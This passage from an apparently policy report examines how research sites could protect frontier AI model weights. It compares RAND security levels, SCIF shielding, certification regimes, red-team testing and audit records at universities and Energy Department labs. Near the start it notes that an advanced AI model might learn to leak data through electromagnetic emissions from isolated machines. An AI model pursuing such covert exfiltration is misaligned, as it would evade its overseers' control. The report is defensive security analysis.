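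Malware can also turn a machine into a transmitter. Researchers have sent data from isolated computers by using disk cables as antennas, producing Wi-Fi signals from the memory circuits, and playing ultrasound through internal speakers. Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced AI model might learn to do something similar with electromagnetic emissions. The draft's rule that only signed programs may run in a weight enclave makes these methods harder, because they require malware on the machine.

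RAND's SL4 benchmark requires protection from eavesdropping and from only the simplest TEMPEST attacks, which a site can largely achieve by choosing the right room. SL5 adds full SCIF-style protection, random noise and delays on external connections, and a model whose running time doesn't depend on the values of its weights.

### What a 100-decibel rack does

The SL5 draft requires shielding around the whole red zone and again around each rack in a weight enclave that processes protected models. The rack must weaken signals by 100 decibels, from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz, or offer equivalent protection. Decibels are logarithmic:

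reduction in power = 10^(decibels ÷ 10) = 10^(100 ÷ 10) = 10,000,000,000

A 1-watt signal inside the rack would therefore be one ten-billionth of a watt outside. In open space, a radio signal's power falls with the square of the distance, so a spy who could otherwise receive the signal from 1 kilometer away would in theory have to come within 1 centimeter.

Small gaps can greatly weaken the shielding. If a worn door seal lets through one millionth of the power, the rack provides only about 60 decibels of shielding, even if its walls are much better. Every opening for power, cooling or data needs its own filter or shielding, and technicians must close the rack properly after each repair. Radio shielding also isn't designed to stop sound. Some links between chips in current AI servers use frequencies above 10 gigahertz.

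Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether racks need the full 100 decibels of shielding, or whether weight enclaves should be isolated by rack, room or building. If a site gave its enclave a well-shielded building of its own, with a wide guarded area around it, the racks might need less shielding.

### What an existing building can add

A research site that already has a machine room can adopt some of these measures much more easily than others. The assessments in the table are rough judgments, except for the costs of radio shielding, which ODNI addresses.

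| Measure | Difficulty in an existing building |
|---|---|
| Guards, visitor logs, searches and phone bans | Low; mostly a matter of staff |
| Card readers, cameras and alarms | Low to moderate |
| A second locked door or a separate room | Moderate, if there is space |
| Entry vestibules | Moderate to high; emergency exits must still work |
| Protected conduit | Moderate within a building, high between buildings |
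| Shielded racks | High; they must suit the power and cooling systems |
| Continuous walls, floor and ceiling | High; work may interrupt the machines |
| Radio shielding for the whole room | Very high; ODNI says it costs significantly more after construction |
| Distance from public space | Usually impossible to change |

A university could probably meet the physical measures at SL3 by renovating a room and hiring guards. At SL4, it would also need a room used only for the weights, with no public space beside it, and many campus buildings may not have such a room. SL5 would in most cases require new construction.

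### Whether SCIF rules suit a large data center

Many SCIFs are offices or meeting rooms where people read documents and talk. An AI data center uses far more power, and nearly all of it becomes heat that must leave through the perimeter. If 20 megawatts of equipment warms the cooling air by 10°C, about 1,700 cubic meters of air must pass through every second. At 3 meters a second, that requires more than 500 square meters of openings in each direction, all of which must be protected against intruders and signal leakage. Water can carry the same heat at about 480 liters a second, through pipes with a total cross-section of roughly a quarter of a square meter each way. Liquid cooling therefore makes a large SCIF much more practical, although metal pipes can carry stray signals out.

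The draft requires utility openings to maintain the perimeter's integrity, but Thiergart and colleagues list the isolation of shared power, cooling and fire suppression between red zones as an open question. They also write that SL5 may need an updated ICD 705 and additional rules for AI data centers.

Maintenance also makes a large site harder to secure. At 100 kilowatts per rack, 20 megawatts would supply 200 racks. If each rack held 18 servers with four accelerators each, the site would have 3,600 servers and 14,400 accelerators. If 5% of the accelerators failed each year, vetted or escorted technicians would have to replace about two a day. If two people spent 15 minutes a week inspecting each server, inspections would take 45 full-time staff. Opening the shielded racks for these inspections would also wear their seals and create opportunities for tampering, so a large site might have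 to inspect them less often.

The US government already runs classified machines of this size. El Capitan, a supercomputer at Livermore for nuclear weapons work, draws about 30 megawatts. But it shows only that classified computing is possible on this scale, since nuclear weapons data is a separate category from the intelligence that SCIFs protect.

A site that only studied finished models could be much smaller. A 2-terabyte model would fit in the memory of 16 accelerators with 192 gigabytes each, housed in two servers that together draw perhaps 30 kilowatts. Ordinary SCIF rules are much easier to apply to a room of this size. A university or laboratory could build such a room without protecting its whole supercomputing hall to the same standard, as long as researchers did not need thousands of accelerators for their experiments.

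### Who should certify the room

The SL5 draft lets a company certify its own red zones but does not settle how much assurance this provides. According to RAND's SL5 benchmark, government accreditation is unnecessary, though RAND advises consulting government bodies for the full specifications.

Government accreditation separates the people who build a SCIF from the person who approves it. Under ODNI's standard, the site security manager oversees the work, inspects it and reports any departure from the security plan to the accrediting official within three business days. The official reviews the design before construction starts, and a certified TEMPEST specialist decides whether the room needs shielding. The SL5 draft would allow the site manager to both oversee the work and approve the site. If the manager found a flaw in a wall, they would have to decide whether to delay the data center's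 opening while their employer lost money on it.

The government also documents its physical security more clearly. ODNI's *ICS 705-02* requires a SCIF's letter of accreditation to state the type of storage and confirm that the SCIF meets the physical, technical and TEMPEST standards. The letter must also list any approved waivers and any standards the SCIF does not meet. Adamo Security's *What’s different in ICS 705-02, released in early 2022*, a vendor's summary, reports that letters must now include an expiration date where one applies.

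Self-certification is attractive mainly because SCIF accreditation may be unavailable. A SCIF project needs a government sponsor to start, and a company or university without classified work would struggle to find one. Bonham and Brown's *Creating SCIFs That Secure and Inspire* also calls the design and accreditation of SCIFs "a complex and exacting process", which is hard to reconcile with the SL5 Task Force's aim of switching to SL5 within six months.

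A government-accredited site may not meet every requirement in the standard. Officials can accept substitute measures, and the 2010 standard let older SCIFs keep operating under the rules in force when they were last accredited. The rules also cover intelligence material in general, so accreditation does not mean that anyone has considered how a thief would copy a model. An agency that wants to exceed the standard must request a waiver and document the risk that justifies the extra protection.

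Outside inspectors could provide some of the independence that self-certification lacks, though they might know less than the government about foreign spying methods. Outside inspection would be especially useful for a neutral site that holds weights for several AI companies, because each company would otherwise have to trust the site's own judgment or inspect the building itself. Intelligence agencies avoid repeated inspections by accepting one another's accreditations when a SCIF has no waivers. AI companies could do the same, but they would first have to agree on a standard and on who may inspect against it.

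## Testing, audits and controls in practice

Accreditation of a room covers its walls, doors and alarms. An AI company that lends its weights to a research site has to rely on the site's existing checks for everything else, from user accounts to log reviews. Those checks differ between university, government and classified sites in who does them and whether they include attempts to break in.

### Who assesses each kind of site

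A university center with no regulated data can decide whether to have an assessment. A center that follows SP 800-171 for a defense contract writes a security plan, checks its compliance with the 110 requirements and reports a score to the Defense Department. Each unmet requirement subtracts one, three or five points from a perfect score of 110, and the lowest possible score is −203. The university's own staff usually do the scoring. SP 800-171 requires periodic assessments and a plan to close any gaps, but it does not require a penetration test, in which testers try to break in.

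A FISMA-moderate system needs an authorization to operate. Assessors test its controls, and a senior official then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The assessors must be independent of the people who run the system (CA-2(1)), though they may work for the same agency. The official may sign before all weaknesses are fixed, as long as the agency lists the open ones with dates for fixing them. Authorization therefore doesn't show how large the remaining risk is. NIST includes penetration testing (CA-8) only in its high baseline, and it doesn't include red-team attack exercises (CA-8(2)) in any of its three baselines. FedRAMP adds both for cloud services at the moderate and high levels.

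Classified systems also need authorization, and the government checks them more closely afterward. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency authorizes and inspects the classified systems of most defense contractors, which must also inspect themselves at least once a year. At the national laboratories, the Energy Department's Office of Enterprise Assessments runs announced and unannounced tests, including simulated attacks. The Defense Department has red teams that the National Security Agency certifies.

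| | University HPC center | FISMA-moderate system | Classified facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor | Usually its own staff | People independent of the system's operators | Government inspectors, plus self-inspection |
| Penetration test | Not required by SP 800-171 | Not required by the baseline | Depends on the system; government red teams exist |
| Published results | Rare; mostly from lawsuits | Summaries by inspectors general and GAO | Rare |

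### CMMC certification at the end of 2026

The Defense Department created CMMC so that it would not have to take contractors' scores on trust. Under the original plan, described in Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025), a Level 2 assessment was due every three years. The department expected about 37% of defense contractors to need Level 2, including 35% that would have needed an accredited outside assessor and 2% that could have assessed themselves. For Level 3, a contractor had to pass the outside assessment for Level 2 and then a government assessment, according to a second Greenberg Traurig guide (2025).

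On July 13, 2026, the department suspended Phase 2 of the program, which would have expanded outside certification from November 10, and all later phases. CNA's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* reports that contractors had complained about the expense and the long waits for an audit. One company with five employees received a quote of just under $200,000 to cover preparation for a Level 2 assessment, the assessor's fee and any fixes.

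During the pause, Defense Department programs may ask only for self-assessments and may not require an outside assessment at Level 2 or a government assessment at Level 3, according to National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2*. Contractors must still meet the SP 800-171 requirements. The department says it will enforce them through self-assessments and selected government-led assessments, according to Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements And Launches Review Of Cybersecurity Certification Program*.

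A September 3 memo told contracting officers to remove the outside assessments from their requirements. In late October, a reform task force outlined short- and medium-term changes to the program, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that the pause was still in effect when small contractors testified to a House subcommittee on November 18. So at the start of December 2026, a university with controlled unclassified information generally had to assess itself but did not need a certificate.

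A university may still want an outside CMMC Level 2 certificate despite the Phase 2 pause. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes a summer 2026 survey of contractors, in which 78.2% already had an outside Level 2 certificate or were still working toward certification. Redspin, which ran the survey, has an interest in the result because it sells these assessments. Universities that work as subcontractors may have little choice, because only 10.6% of subcontractors said that the companies above them had paused their own CMMC requirements.

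The suspension does not change RAND's SL3 benchmark, because RAND cites only the security measures in CMMC Level 3 and explicitly leaves out the assessment process. A research site can still adopt those measures, but the Defense Department can no longer require an assessment of them in its contracts. An AI company would have to send its own assessors or rely on the site's own account.

Cummings (2026), in *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*, reports that EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, told the Defense Department that managing and documenting compliance often costs more than the security measures themselves, and that universities could spend the difference on reducing risk. It added that universities often do defense research in fairly open buildings where they also teach. EDUCAUSE has a stake in the matter because it represents institutions that pay for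 compliance, but its complaint about paperwork is plausible. The Defense Department's chief information officer has also said that CMMC should depend less on assessments at a single point in time, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026).

EDUCAUSE was less happy about what might replace certification, because a university honestly trying to comply could face expensive litigation if the department relies on self-assessment and sues over false scores. It asked for legal protection for universities that follow published guidance and document their efforts.

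### From annual reviews to attempts to steal the weights

RAND's benchmarks depend much more on simulated attacks than any of these regimes do.

| Level | Tests |
|---|---|
| SL1 | The security team looks for flaws at least once a year |
| SL2 | An accredited outside organization reviews the system and tries to break in before anyone considers it secure; rewards for people who report flaws |
| SL3 | Continuous penetration testing, including of buildings; attacks by an elite outside team |
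| SL4 | Ongoing research into attacks on the weight interface; manual and automated attempts to take the weights out; testers with experience of intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | An active search for unknown flaws in crucial software |

A university center or a FISMA-moderate system can follow all its rules and still fall short of SL2 because it has not had an outside penetration test. This gap is easy to close, since many firms sell such tests and they require no new building or hardware.

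SL3 is more demanding. The outside team should have a record of finding serious flaws and enough money for complicated attacks. It gets the system's design and code, employee credentials to test for insider threats, and anything else it requests that would let it test more of the system. RAND also wants the team to test each of the site's two independent security layers separately, and counts the failure of either one as a failure of the whole system, even if the testers never reach the weights.

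Testers' privileges, such as access to the design documents, partly make up for real attackers' advantage in time and staff. An OC3 operation has up to ten experienced professionals for several months, which a well-funded outside team could roughly match. An OC4 operation can have 100 people for a year, or about 5,200 person-weeks. Five testers working for eight weeks put in 40 person-weeks, less than 1% of that. The documents save the testers much of the time a real attacker would spend learning how the system works, but probably not enough to close such a large gap.

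The SL4 tests, in which testers try to take the weights out, suit a research site well. The site could use a file of random numbers the same size as the model, so a successful attempt would leak nothing. It could also run the test before any AI company had agreed to send its weights. On an ordinary university cluster, an authorized user could probably copy the file out without breaking any rule.

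Commercial testers cannot fully imitate an intelligence service. Nevo proposes quarterly exercises against strategically important AI systems, led by the National Security Agency, US Cyber Command and the CIA. The teams would combine digital attacks with physical intrusion and deception, and test with insider credentials. AI companies would have to quickly fix any critical problems the teams found. Classified facilities already have some access to government testers, which gives them an advantage over universities at SL4. However, their existing programs may never have tested for model theft.

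### How much a failed attack proves

Even a very good red team can more easily show that a site is below a level than that it has reached one. Suppose each attack has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that all n attempts fail is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

RAND's lowest feasibility score covers attacks with up to a 20% chance of success. If the true chance were 20%, a team would still fail 14 times in a row about 4% of the time. A site would therefore need 14 consecutive failed attacks to be about 95% confident that the chance was below 20%. At one attempt in each of Nevo's quarterly exercises, this would take three and a half years and cover only one kind of attack.

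In practice the evidence would be weaker still, because two attempts by the same team are not really independent and the site will change its software and staff between exercises. But one successful attack exposes a gap and usually shows the site what to fix. A company choosing a host should therefore ask what the last red team achieved and how long the repairs took. A report with no findings may only mean that the testers had too little time or access.

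### False scores at two universities

Two legal settlements show how far a university's self-assessment can be from its actual security. Both were in cases under the False Claims Act, which lets the US government recover money from anyone who makes false claims for payment. The Act also lets whistleblowers bring cases and share the proceeds.

In October 2024, the Justice Department announced that Penn State would pay $1.25 million to settle allegations about 15 contracts or subcontracts involving the Defense Department and NASA. The government alleged that between 2018 and 2023 the university had not implemented required SP 800-171 controls, had misstated when it would do so, and had not followed through on its plans. The whistleblower was a former chief information officer of the university's Applied Research Laboratory.

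In September 2025, Georgia Tech's research corporation agreed to pay $875,000 in a case about Air Force and DARPA contracts at a cybersecurity research laboratory. According to the government, the laboratory had no security plan until at least February 2020 and did not run antivirus software until December 2021. In December 2020, Georgia Tech reported a campus-wide score of 98 out of 110. The government alleged that this score was for a "fictitious" environment and did not apply to any real system that held the protected data.

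Neither settlement is a finding of liability, and Georgia Tech had rejected the accusations and said that no information had leaked. The cases also don't show how common false scores are, because both came to light through employees who knew the systems and were willing to sue. Still, an AI company that saw only a score of 98 would have thought the laboratory's security was close to perfect. It would have learned more by asking which machines the score covered.

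### What auditors found at Energy Department sites

Government laboratories have more published audits. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) in *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022). NNSA is the part of the Energy Department that maintains the nuclear stockpile and oversees Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. GAO checked six basic practices for managing cyber risk. For ordinary information technology, which includes computers used in weapons design, NNSA had fully adopted four of the six, and its site contractors had fully adopted three.

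Both lacked a complete strategy for continuous monitoring. Three of the seven site contractors did not think their contracts required them to oversee their subcontractors' cybersecurity. This matters for supercomputers because outside firms often maintain them. GAO made nine recommendations. In 2023 it reported that the Energy Department had still not fully carried out the insider threat program it set up in 2014.

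The Energy Department's inspector general reviews the department's unclassified systems every year, as FISMA requires. These reviews have repeatedly found weaknesses in how individual sites handle software updates, system settings and access controls, all of which are among the basics that RAND expects at SL1 and SL2. The weaknesses occurred even though the department has far more security staff than a university computing center.

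However, GAO mostly compared policies and documents with federal guidance. A monitoring strategy can lack a section without giving a spy a way in, or be complete but not followed. The findings suggest that even sites with nuclear missions carry out their own rules unevenly.

### Evidence from research computing centers

There is much less published evidence on university supercomputers, and it is more anecdotal. Shah reports on a November 2022 workshop, the first NIST had organized on supercomputer security. An engineer from the chipmaker NVIDIA, speaking for himself, said he had asked people that week how much they cared about security and heard answers like "absolutely none." Audience members complained that vendors ignored security because their contracts promised a certain speed.

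When someone asked whether any major US supercomputers had been breached, the audience laughed, because centers typically don't disclose breaches. The only example anyone offered was a European supercomputer that intruders had used to mine cryptocurrency in 2020. Those intruders wanted computing time, but someone with that kind of access might also have been able to read other users' files.

The workshop is poor evidence of how common such neglect is. People who attend a security workshop are more likely than others to be worried about security, and nobody counted how many centers had which controls. Some centers also do more than the mood of the workshop suggests. At MIT, a second person always checks requests for access to the supercomputers, though a staff member acknowledged that this does not remove the risk. Comparing centers properly would require a survey with the same questions for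 each one, such as when an outside team last tried to break in.

### The 2025 SharePoint intrusions

A breach at the NNSA shows why it matters which network holds the weights. In July 2025, intruders exploited a previously unknown flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, at many organizations that ran it on their own servers. Microsoft attributed some of the attacks to Chinese state groups. The Energy Department said the attacks began affecting it on July 18 and that the NNSA was among the parts affected.

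The department said the attack reached very few systems, largely because most of its staff used Microsoft's cloud version, which did not have the flaw. Bloomberg reported that no sensitive or classified information was known to have been compromised at the NNSA. The NNSA keeps its classified weapons data on separate networks that are not connected to the internet.

The agency's nuclear mission would not have protected any model weights that a laboratory kept on one of the affected servers, or on a machine the intruders could reach from one, and the choice between two versions of an office product mattered more. A classified network might have had the same flaw in the same software, but an intruder on the internet would have had no direct way to exploit it.

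The incident did not really test the classified network, though. The intruders attacked many organizations through one common product, and no public evidence shows that they tried to cross into it from the unclassified side. A state that wanted one particular file on a classified machine would probably use a different method, perhaps with an insider's help. Outsiders also cannot easily confirm an agency's statement that it lost nothing classified.

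### Whether compliance says anything about a state attacker

Critics of compliance argue that a site can pass every audit and still lose its weights to an intelligence service. Assessors work through a list of controls, and most of the lists that research sites follow do not assume a state attacker. They also cannot check for flaws that nobody on the defending side knows about. RAND cites an earlier study in which the median time between an attacker's discovery of such a flaw and its discovery by an outside party was five years. If the chance of discovery stays constant, the share of flaws that are still secret after t years is:

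2^(−t/5)

At this rate, about 66% of the secret flaws that an attacker held at one CMMC Level 2 assessment would still be secret at the next, three years later. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for software flaws, has counted an average of 30 flaws a year since 2014 that attackers used before the flaws were officially discovered. RAND treats this as a minimum, since nobody can count the ones that remain hidden.

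The argument for audits is that states also exploit ordinary weaknesses, which takes fewer resources and is less risky than using up a secret flaw. An assessor can find a missing update, a shared password or an account that should have been closed. The audit also records who is responsible for each repair and when it is due. Outsiders know that the NNSA's contractors disagreed about who was responsible for subcontractors only because the agency was audited.

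A failed audit is good evidence that a site is below SL2 or SL3 on RAND's scale, because criminals can exploit the gaps it finds. But passing an audit is weak evidence that a site meets SL4, where attackers are likely to have methods the auditors never considered. Companies should therefore treat compliance as a minimum and look to attack exercises, isolation and limits on copying for evidence of stronger security.

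### Why published failures mislead

Audits are meant to find problems, so a frequently audited site will look worse on paper than one that is never audited. GAO's reports are therefore not evidence that the nuclear laboratories are less secure than university centers. A university center without regulated data may have no comparable report only because nobody has audited it.

The public record can also undercount thefts, because a state that steals a file will try to leave no sign of it. Classified sites are the most attractive targets for such thefts, and the government rarely publishes what its inspectors find there. A lack of known thefts could therefore mean good security, poor detection or secrecy.

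It is more useful to ask which incidents a site would have noticed than to count incidents, because counting corrects for neither bias. A clean history is weak evidence of security at a center that keeps 30 days of logs and has never had an outside test. It is stronger evidence at a site where a skilled team regularly runs test attacks and the security staff usually catch them.

### How secure the AI companies are

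A host can protect weights as well as the company that made them without having perfect security. The companies say fairly little about their own security levels. In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had put in place its ASL-3 security standard, with more than 100 controls, including early limits on how fast data can leave its systems. It aimed these measures at criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and most insiders. It excluded sophisticated insiders, insiders working for a state and the most capable state attackers. This aim is roughly close to SL3 on RAND's scale, but Anthropic's announcement was not an independent audit.

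Nevo's 2025 review found that other companies' commitments were less ambitious. Google DeepMind planned to raise its security only to SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI did not commit to any concrete security measures for models with a similar risk. These were promises, and a company's actual security can be better or worse.

The most direct estimate comes from *Security*, a May 2025 talk by a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force (Thiergart, 2025). Thiergart judged that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3. A few of the most advanced might have begun some SL4 measures, while others were much lower. Thiergart presented this as a personal estimate because the companies do not publish the information.

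Some details in the talk suggest that even SL2 had not been fully implemented. Researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, which SL2 rules out. Thiergart also mentioned that an engineer at Google, which many regard as a leader in security, had taken more than 500 documents about chip design. SL3 is meant to stop this kind of insider theft.

All of these statements date from 2025, and the companies may have improved since then. If Thiergart's estimate is still roughly right, a research site at a solid SL3 would be at least as secure as most of the companies that developed the weights. A shared university cluster would usually be less secure than those companies. A classified facility would probably have stronger guards, screening and isolation from the internet, though a company might have better engineers to protect the software around the model.

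Matching the developer still doesn't make a second copy free of risk. The developer keeps its own copy, so a thief can choose between two targets. If the chance of theft in a given year is a at the company and b at the host, and the two are independent, the chance that at least one copy is stolen is:

a + b − ab

If the company and the host each had an illustrative 5% risk, the total would be 9.75%, almost double the company's risk alone. If the host's risk were 1%, the total would be 5.95%. A company might accept the larger figure to allow outside research, but it would have good reason to ask for a host clearly more secure than its own offices.
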